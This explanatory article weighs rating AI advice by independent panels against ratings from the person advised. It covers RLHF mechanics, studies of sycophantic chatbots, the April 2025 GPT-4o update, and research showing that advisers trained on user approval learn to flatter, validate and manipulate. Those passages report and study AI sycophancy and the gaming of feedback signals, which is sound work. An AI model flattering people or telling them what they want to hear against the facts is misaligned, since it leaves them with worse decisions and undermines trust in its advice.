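# Rating AI advice by independent panels instead of by the person advised

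## What does it mean to have a panel rate advice given to someone else?

Companies train AI assistants partly on ratings. People mark which of a system's answers they think are better, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more answers like those. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it for assistants that write computer code or summarise documents as well as for those that give advice. Advice is more complicated to rate because the person who asked for it seems the natural judge but often has a favourite answer before asking.

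The principal is the person an AI advises and should act for. The approval signal is the principal's own rating of the advice, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a satisfaction score. An AI trained on that signal earns reward for pleasing the principal. Often that means giving good advice, but it can also mean sycophancy, which is agreeing with, validating or flattering someone when the facts warrant correction or doubt. One remedy is to have a panel of several other people rate the advice instead of the principal. The panel may be made up of experts or a cross-section of the public. Developers sometimes replace these people with AI systems, called AI raters.

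A chief executive has announced that her company will merge with a rival, but she has not yet signed the contracts. She asks an AI adviser whether to go ahead, and it produces two answers, one praising the plan and one warning that the price is too high. She has already told investors and the press that the merger is a good idea, so she would probably rate the praise higher. An independent panel might prefer the warning, but that alone would not show that the panel's ratings would make the AI a better adviser.

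### How ratings shape an adviser

The process has four steps, and the raters take part in only one of them.

First, people compare answers. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Raters, called labellers in the paper, ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and records of this kind are called preference data.

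Second, the developer trains a reward model on the preference data. This is a separate model that takes in a question and an answer and gives out a single number. The difference between two numbers stands for the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives the praise a score of 2 and the warning a score of 1, it predicts that a rater would choose the praise about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that raters made.

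Third, the adviser answers more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use a reward model so that no human has to read the answers at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 requests without human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant drifted far from the model they had started with, because hard training against a reward model tends to produce answers that score well only because of its errors. Developers often combine several scores. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it considers.

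Fourth, the cycle repeats. Raters compare the new adviser's answers, and the developer trains a new reward model and then a newer adviser. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) repeated the cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks at the AI company Anthropic. Repetition can compound the influence of the raters' tastes, good and bad, because each round begins with an adviser that did well in the previous one.

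Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of algorithms that leave out the reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the preference data. The raters' choices still determine how the assistant's advice changes.

The formula doesn't identify the rater, so a developer could replace the chief executive's choices with a panel's, change nothing else, and end up with an adviser that has different habits. This substitution is easy to engineer, but finding the right people and showing them the right things is harder.

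### Who asks and who rates

In the simplest arrangement, the person who asked the question rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect these first-party ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers want such ratings because they cost nothing, track the satisfaction that keeps customers coming back, and could help tailor the assistant to each user. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

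Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, also has the people who ask for answers judge them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that a visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its founders chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not hold thousands of strangers to one marking scheme, and later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend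 during 2024. Visitors had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing how they compared one answer with another.

Arena uses the votes to rank models, not to train them, but they may still influence training. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shares conversations with model providers after removing identifying details, and under its earlier name, LMArena, it told visitors that their preferences had already changed how companies train models. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers trying out new systems. Such a visitor can ask about a merger and vote on the answer without owning shares in either company, so an Arena vote is a first-party rating with less at stake than the chief executive's.

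A paid worker can also play the person asking for advice. Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset (HH-RLHF) this way. For the helpfulness part, workers asked the assistant for help or advice on any subject they liked and, at each turn of the conversation, picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. When the researchers rated a sample of the same answers themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time (chance agreement would be 50%). A worker who types in the chief executive's question is formally a first-party rater, but has announced nothing to the press and is not affected by the adviser's answer.

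In the third arrangement, third-party rating, the rater did not ask the question and will not live with the answer. The classic case is the labelling for InstructGPT. OpenAI's customers typed requests into a test page called the Playground, and about 40 contractors ranked the assistant's answers. OpenAI had hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. For the first version, the contractors also wrote some requests. OpenAI instructed them to infer as best they could what the customer had wanted, and to skip a request if the task was very unclear.

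Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the assistant reflected the preferences of the contractors, who were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It also reflected the researchers' own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers had an influence through what they chose to ask, but they were not typical of the world's users, since they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. A customer's wishes could also differ from those of the people the customer served. For example, a company might want an assistant that keeps visitors on its platform for as long as possible, which the visitors might not want. The contractors saw only the text of a request and did not know the setting in which someone would read the answer.

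InstructGPT used outside raters but hardly a panel, since most comparisons went to only one contractor each, to save money. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a newer dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, comes closer. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to requests that other people had put to chatbots. The more than 6,400 raters came from 77 countries and regions; those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Each rater wrote a sentence or two of justification. The researchers averaged the three scores that lay closest together and threw out any item on which even those three were far apart. This is an aggregation rule, a method for turning several ratings into one training signal, and it can remove questions that divide competent people, as the merger might.

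Outsiders can also help shape an assistant's rules instead of its answers. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had gathered the views of over 1,000 people worldwide and used them to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. None of these arrangements has replaced the others. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still listed information from users and human trainers among the model's training data.

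### What "independent" can mean

People who recommend an independent panel may have any of three properties in mind.

One kind of independence is that the rater is not the person being flattered. When the adviser calls a chief executive's merger plan bold, the compliment goes to the chief executive, not to a panellist who reads the same sentence. Every third-party rater has this kind of independence by definition, but it is limited, because a panellist who believes in large mergers will still find their own opinion confirmed.

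Another requirement is that the rater has nothing to gain from the principal's favour. Her finance director did not ask the question but fails this test because she decides the director's pay. The investment bank also fails because it collects its fee when the deal closes. Anonymous contractors have nothing to gain from the principal, but they work for the developer, which has its own interest in satisfied customers.

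The remaining property is that each rater scores without seeing the others' scores. If a famous banker announces a verdict and four colleagues then follow it, the panel's five ratings may reflect only one opinion. Raters who share a chat room, as InstructGPT's did, are only partly independent. The chat room makes their ratings more consistent, partly by spreading the researchers' view of the hard cases. Even separate scoring cannot remove a shared bias, which is an error the raters already had in common.

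A panel can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, if the chief executive's own directors voted by secret ballot, they would score the advice separately but would still owe her their seats.

### The hope and the difficulties

The argument for replacing the chief executive's ratings with a panel's is that a panellist has no announcement to defend and can weigh the warning about the price on its merits. If panellists reward such warnings when the facts support them, an adviser trained on their ratings will give them more often. The chief executive will then hear warnings that an adviser trained on her own ratings would have learned to leave out.

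Some early evidence points in this direction, though the study only resembles replacing the advised person's rating with a panel's. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, to rejudge 160 pairs of answers that Arena visitors had already voted on. The experts agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to visitors making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. But the experts were also told to check facts with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair. This extra care may explain the difference better than the fact that they were outsiders, and the study did not measure flattery.

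OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also loosely suggests that testers can notice problems that users' approval doesn't reveal. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they had not identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Panel ratings face four difficulties. Raters may themselves prefer agreeable answers. They may also fail to notice when an AI is agreeing with the person it advises. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found that lay readers caught only 60% of the cases in which clinically trained raters judged that an AI had endorsed a distressed person's view of events. Raters also disagree about what good advice is. They weigh empathy against directness and caution against helpfulness differently,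 as OpenAI observed when it released a dataset on such conflicts, and *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Finally, an adviser may learn to please the panel instead of the person it advises, since Williams and colleagues write that any form of feedback "will be at least somewhat imperfect and gameable".

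The last difficulty is that a panel cannot know some things about the person advised. Outsiders struggle to identify even the feelings behind a short written post. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), their labels matched the writers' own with a kappa between 0 and 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel reading the chief executive's question would have even less information if, for example, her company's main lender had privately made the merger a condition of its next loan.

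## What goes wrong when the person advised does the rating?

The case against the approval signal holds only if people give higher ratings to advice that agrees with them and such advice leaves them worse off. If the chief executive enjoyed praise but decided just as well after hearing it, training on her ratings would do little harm. If flattery misled her but also annoyed her, she would rate it low and training would remove it. Experiments published in 2026 give fairly good evidence that people rate an adviser that agrees with them higher than one that openly disagrees, but they conflict on whether advice that agrees with people leaves them worse off.

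### Advice about people's own conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both claims in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often AI advisers side with the person asking. They gave 11 models from seven developers more than 11,000 requests and statements, and used an AI judge to mark whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the person had done or proposed to do. On average, the models endorsed it 49% more often than people did. The human answers to ordinary requests for advice came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

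A harder test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer is in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models seldom told people directly that they were right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of someone who had pretended to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend. A model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

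The Reddit voters are a rough stand-in for a human panel, although they judged the writer's conduct, not the AI's answers. In July 2026 *Science* published Shaoshuai Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which questioned the study's methods. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had compared the models with people who had no stake in the dispute because users often treat an AI as a neutral outsider. They accepted that friends or relatives might have answered differently.

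The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial products do, and the other disapproved of them.

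A single conversation changed what people intended to do. After the live chat, participants who had talked to the affirming AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical AI, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had talked to the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the affirming one.

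Participants nevertheless rated the affirming AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted that AI more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. They also judged the two versions equally objective, which suggests that they did not notice when the AI was taking their side. The difference in quality ratings was at least as large among people who only imagined the dispute as among people discussing their own. A panellist who tries to see things as the person advised does may therefore also favour replies that agree with that person.

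Each participant in these experiments met only one version of the AI, whereas preference data usually come from a choice between answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AIs and pick the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic AI over a neutral one and one that challenged them. They were more likely than the others to say that the AI they picked understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The chief executive could likewise choose the answer that made her feel understood while suspecting that the other was better advice, and a reward model would learn only which answer she chose.

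The evidence that affirmation harms people's judgement is weaker than the evidence that they like it. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than endorsement making them stubborn. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. They found that, after one conversation, participants who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so both results can be right, but the harm may be smaller when flattery is compared with neutrality.

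### Accuracy under pressure and approval

Cheng and colleagues made their AI either endorse or disapprove, but a developer is more likely to ask whether users would accept an adviser somewhat more candid than their current one. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The objective persona had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The baseline persona had no special instructions. The soft-sycophantic persona supported the user and criticised gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona agreed even at the expense of the facts.

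The researchers first put the personas through standard tests without human participants. In one, the AI answers a factual question and a user then repeatedly argues for a different answer. After the arguments, 81.9% of the objective persona's answers were correct, compared with 59.6% of the baseline's. On a general knowledge test with no such pressure, all four personas scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions changed how readily the model gave in but had little effect on its knowledge.

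Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas: whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the AI on five-point scales. The table shows the accuracy test results beside these ratings, which Naveed and Fain adjusted for differences between participants.

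| Persona | Correct answers under pressure | Respect, in points above objective | Satisfaction, in points above objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The objective persona was the most accurate, but it got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and participants trusted it less than the baseline. They did not rate the openly sycophantic personas significantly above the baseline on any of these measures. These ratings would give a developer good reason to avoid the objective persona but no reason to make the baseline more flattering. The baseline already flattered users a good deal. In one test of contested opinions, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, while an adviser that ignored the user's view would agree about 50%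 of the time.

The participants discussed policies on which reasonable people differ and never saw the factual questions used to measure accuracy, so the results don't show that they preferred false answers to true ones. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the AI's tone along with its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the way the objective persona disagreed. If so, a developer could recover some of the lost approval by making a candid adviser more polite, without changing who does the rating.

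In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one about a wrongly delivered pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with a persona's feedback. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, while those who worked with the soft-sycophantic one added about 7. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, though the tasks may have been too easy to show one.

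### Advice that moved people away from their first leaning

The main evidence against the worried view comes from an economics paper, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). It studied 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Each participant faced ten of these decisions, and for each one they read about it and said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once, or first talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

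The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person already leaned. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning towards a high number and those leaning towards a low one should have ended further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the change in the distance between the two groups as

$$\Delta = \beta_{\text{up}} - \beta_{\text{down}} = -0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

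where $\beta_{\text{up}}$ is the effect of the chat on the choices of people leaning up, $\beta_{\text{down}}$ is its effect on people leaning down, and the unit is the standard deviation of choices made without a chat. Each group moved towards the other. Without a chat they stood about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the distance. On questions with a correct answer, it also made people more accurate. Few specialists had expected this: of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive the groups apart.

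Extra sycophancy did cancel most of the benefit of asking for advice. When the chatbot was instructed to flatter, 77% of the considerations it raised were supporting, and the two groups then ended about as far apart as if they had consulted nobody.

Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, and the last is on the edge of statistical significance, but all three count against the idea that users always want more flattery. The difference between models was larger. Participants rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, so approval does carry some information about quality. The researchers also put the same opening messages to 102 other models, some current in September 2026. Every model favoured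 the user's side on average, but the researchers found no upward trend in this bias after 2024.

### Why the findings differ

The findings conflict partly because the teams compared different advisers. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing advisers with disapproving ones, Ibrahim and colleagues compared them with neutral and challenging ones, and in both cases people preferred the endorsing advisers. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with a more agreeable one, and people slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Naveed and Fain covered the whole range and found that approval rose from the objective persona to the baseline and then levelled off. The results suggest that people mark down an adviser that is more candid than they are used to but gain little from one that is more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that companies have already brought their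 models close to the level of validation that users like best.

On that reading, the chief executive's ratings would keep her adviser about as agreeable as it is now, rather than making it ever more flattering, and would penalise the warning about the price. However, this pattern is pieced together from studies with different models, tasks and questions, and only the 200 people in Naveed and Fain's first study rated the full range.

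The teams also compared sycophantic advisers with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people decide better with one than with no adviser, and Cheng and colleagues asked whether people behave better with one than with a critical adviser. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still be worse than a franker one. The second comparison matters more for deciding who should rate, because the adviser will exist whoever does the rating.

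The task probably matters too. A chatbot that explains how tax bands work gives people information they lacked, even if it also compliments their first guess. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. In a quarrel, the AI has only one party's account and few independent facts to add, so its verdict on who was right makes up more of the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved. The merger combines the two kinds of task, because the price can be calculated but the chief executive has staked her reputation on the deal.

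Conlon and Schwardmann also offer the explanation that people expect chatbots to agree with them and discount what they hear. Consistent with this, participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. But Cheng and colleagues' participants found the affirming AI as objective as the critical one, which is hard to reconcile with people discounting its agreement. Perhaps people can discount flattery about a tax estimate more easily than flattery about themselves.

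All of these experiments had lower stakes than a merger. Conlon and Schwardmann paid bonuses of a few dollars for many of the decisions and left others hypothetical. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall relatively minor conflicts, to spare them distress. People also stated their leaning privately, minutes before the advice, whereas the chief executive has already told investors and the press. A public commitment probably makes agreement more welcome and a warning less so, but these studies did not test that.

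### The GPT-4o update

Unlike Williams and colleagues, who trained an adviser on the approval of simulated users, the experiments also only collected ratings and did not train an adviser on them. Training on ordinary preference data may produce only a little sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, though the difference varies between datasets. By contrast, OpenAI included real users' approval in the training of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a public product.

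OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was behaving badly and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

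In the first of its two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change which ratings count, but the person advised would still do the rating.

OpenAI's second account, on 2 May, said the update had combined the thumbs signal with other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that signal came from outside raters, as InstructGPT's did, the update did roughly the reverse of switching to a panel, because it gave more weight to users' ratings and less to those of outside raters.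 But OpenAI did not describe the signal or separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

Before the release, approval from a small share of ChatGPT's users outweighed the doubts of expert testers. OpenAI had looked at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers and their usage. The testers were OpenAI's own experienced model designers, and the company says some were more concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy. Its release process had no formal test for sycophancy, which might have settled the matter.

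Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give the testers more credit, based on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users had preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found it "off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the problem as sycophancy before the release.

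Outside judges and users seldom disagree this visibly about a deployed system. A company usually keeps its pre-release tests private and rarely releases a version that its own reviewers distrust, so nobody learns whether the reviewers were right. Here, testers and users judged the same model and disagreed. The company acted on the users' verdict, changed its mind within three days, and later explained why in public. The testers were a panel only in a limited sense. They were not the people being flattered, but they worked for the developer and gave informal impressions of a finished model instead of ratings that could be used to train one.

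Many users also complained about the flattery once the model was public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said it had potential. Someone who asks as a joke has no stake in the plan and can judge the answer much as an outsider would. The users in OpenAI's trial had presumably asked mostly about things they cared about.

OpenAI remained under pressure to please users after the episode. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated people less, and some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

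## Do outside raters reward agreement less than the person advised?

If a panel enjoyed flattery as much as the chief executive does, an adviser trained on its ratings would flatter her just as much. The case for a panel therefore depends on its members rewarding flattery less than she does. Psychologists looked for this kind of difference long before chatbots existed, by comparing people who receive a compliment with people who watch someone else receive it. On the whole, bystanders seem harder to win over, but the difference is modest and some experiments don't find it.

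### Bystanders to flattery

Psychologists call behaviour meant to make another person like you ingratiation. It includes compliments, favours and shows of support. In the usual comparison, described in psychologist Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, one group of participants meets an ingratiating actor, and another watches the same episode directed at someone else. The watchers tend to notice the ingratiation quickly, while the targets are less suspicious. Watchers spot it most easily when a junior person flatters a senior one, because the junior person obviously depends on the senior one's favour.

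According to the trade magazine ISHN, students in experiments that Vonk published in 2002 generally liked the people who praised them, whether or not they believed the praise. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023) cite the same experiments in *Too Naïve to Lead* as evidence that bystanders are more likely than the person praised to see a selfish motive behind a compliment. If flattery works even on people who doubt it, warning the chief executive about sycophancy would not make her a neutral rater.

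Rogers and colleagues ran thirteen studies, with 4,612 participants, on what bystanders think of a leader who does favours for a flatterer. Bystanders often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and they thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. A panel rating AI advice, though, would be judging the flatterer's words rather than the leader.

Gordon's (1996) review, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation raised evaluations of performance slightly and liking considerably more, and that the effects depended on whether the rater was the target of the ingratiation or only an observer. Peck and Levashina's (2017) review, *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, collected correlations between how much job candidates tried to manage the impression they made in interviews and the ratings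 they received. It separated interviews rated by the interviewer from those rated by an observer.

| What the candidate did | Correlation when the interviewer rated | Correlation when an observer rated |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, agreed with or did favours for the interviewer | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Promoted themselves | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| All tactics | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Ingratiation accounted for about 4% of the variation in interviewers' ratings (a correlation of 0.21) and less than 1% of the variation in observers' ratings (a correlation of 0.09). Observers therefore rewarded ingratiation less, though interviewers did not reward it much either.

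The second row of the table makes the first harder to interpret. Boasting also worked better on interviewers than on observers, by at least as wide a margin, and vanity can't explain that because a candidate who boasts isn't flattering the interviewer. Peck and Levashina suggest that interviewers have too much to do. They must ask questions, listen and judge the candidate at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the candidate's charm from the content of the answers. The chief executive has no interview to run when she reads her adviser's reply, so to the extent that workload explains the gap, the gap is weak evidence about her.

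The observer figures are also based on only eight results from 943 people, and the interviewers and observers mostly come from different studies. For all tactics together, the plausible range for the observers' correlation is −0.06 to 0.29, which overlaps with the interviewers' range of 0.19 to 0.35.

Bystanders can also rate a flatterer more highly. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, Cavazza and Guidetti had Italian students read a speech by a fictional candidate for a student post. In some versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of a particular department. Students of that department rated him highest, and students who read a speech without the compliment rated him lowest. Students who read a compliment to another department fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. In a larger second experiment, the candidate ran for political office and praised either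 university students or farmers. This time, the compliment improved his ratings among bystanders as well as among the people he praised. The researchers suggest that people who hear someone speak kindly of others conclude that the speaker is kind.

That explanation may fit an AI adviser better than the one about selfish motives does. Bystanders distrust the ambitious employee because they can see what the employee wants from the boss. A chatbot isn't after a promotion, so a panellist who reads its praise of the merger may see no motive to distrust and find the praise warm. The company behind the chatbot does have a motive, since it wants the chief executive to keep using the product, but a panellist would notice that motive only by thinking of the company.

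A bystander's dislike of flattery can also come from envy rather than good judgement. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied compliments that appeared sincere. Observers may think well of the flatterer on reflection, but they also spontaneously compare themselves with the person flattered, which produces a more negative reaction. A panel of rival executives might therefore mark down praise of the merger out of envy, even if the merger deserved it.

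### Thinking about someone else's problem

Panellists may also have an advantage because the problem isn't their own. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Kross asked people in long-term relationships to imagine either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. The researchers scored how wisely participants reasoned about what might happen next, for example whether they recognised the limits of what they knew, considered other points of view and looked for a compromise. Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's trouble than about their own.

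This supports using outsiders, but there may be a cheaper alternative. When Grossmann and Kross told people to think about their own problem from an outsider's point of view, the difference disappeared. A developer could apply this to the approval signal by asking the chief executive which answer she would want a friend in her position to receive. She might then judge with some of a panel's detachment while still drawing on her knowledge of the company. But this might fail because she has already defended the merger in public, whereas the people in the experiment had not committed themselves to anything.

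Developers often tell raters to imagine themselves as the person asking. A panellist who does so faithfully may lose the detachment that made an outsider worth hiring, since Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the affirming AI even when they only imagined a dispute.

### Agreement in three sets of preference data

Neither the studies of flattery nor the work by Grossmann and Kross involved rating an AI's advice. The largest comparison that does is in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by a team at Meta. It covers three datasets of human choices between answers: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and three members of the Meta team had helped create it.

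The team kept only conversations in which the user had made some claim. An AI judge then placed each answer on a scale from 0, for strongly challenging the claim, to 6, for explicitly validating it. In between came softer challenges, clarifying questions, neutral replies, failures to mention a problem, and implied agreement. For each pair of answers the team checked whether the rater had preferred the more agreeable one, and summed this up as

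$$\text{margin} = P(\text{preferred answer is more agreeable}) - P(\text{preferred answer is less agreeable})$$

In HH-RLHF, for example, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. The margin is the difference, 10.6 percentage points. It would be zero if raters ignored agreement and nothing they cared about was correlated with it.

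The judge also labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The table gives the margins in percentage points.

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
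| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small, partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. Almost 70% of pairs in Community Alignment were ties of this kind, which left its raters fewer chances to reward agreement. Without the ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and just over 52% of the time in Community Alignment, so ties explain only part of the difference between the datasets.

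The bottom row matters most for advice. It concerns moral and interpersonal claims, such as a tenant's belief that a negligent landlord deserves to have his ratings destroyed by reviews from several accounts. When such a claim was invalid, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a wider margin than when a factual claim was true. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. This contrast strongly favours the case for replacing first-party ratings with a panel's.

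HH-RLHF's workers wrote their own requests, so they were first-party raters, as Arena's visitors were. If writing the question were what made people reward agreement, the two datasets should have similar margins in the bottom row, but HH-RLHF's is only 3.4 points.

The difference may come from how much the rater cared about the answer. An Arena visitor might describe a real quarrel, while a paid worker probably made one up. The team's figures on stakes, meaning the harm that would follow if the adviser wrongly agreed, fit this idea. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. Perhaps people with a real problem want agreement most when much depends on it, while people who invented their problem notice that agreement would be dangerous. If so, panellists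 should do well, because they have no personal stake in the answer either. But this explanation came after the results, and nobody recorded how much the raters cared.

The three datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to test first-party against third-party rating. Arena's visitors chose to come and voted for whatever they liked. HH-RLHF's workers were paid to pick the more helpful and honest answer. Community Alignment's annotators took part in a project about how values differ between people, which may have encouraged them to think about values as they chose. The three groups also saw different questions, so an invalid moral claim on Arena may be quite unlike one in HH-RLHF. The answers differ too, because Arena usually pairs two different models, and a visitor who prefers the more capable model may happen to pick the more agreeable one. None of the three datasets had a panel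 rate advice meant for someone else who needed it.

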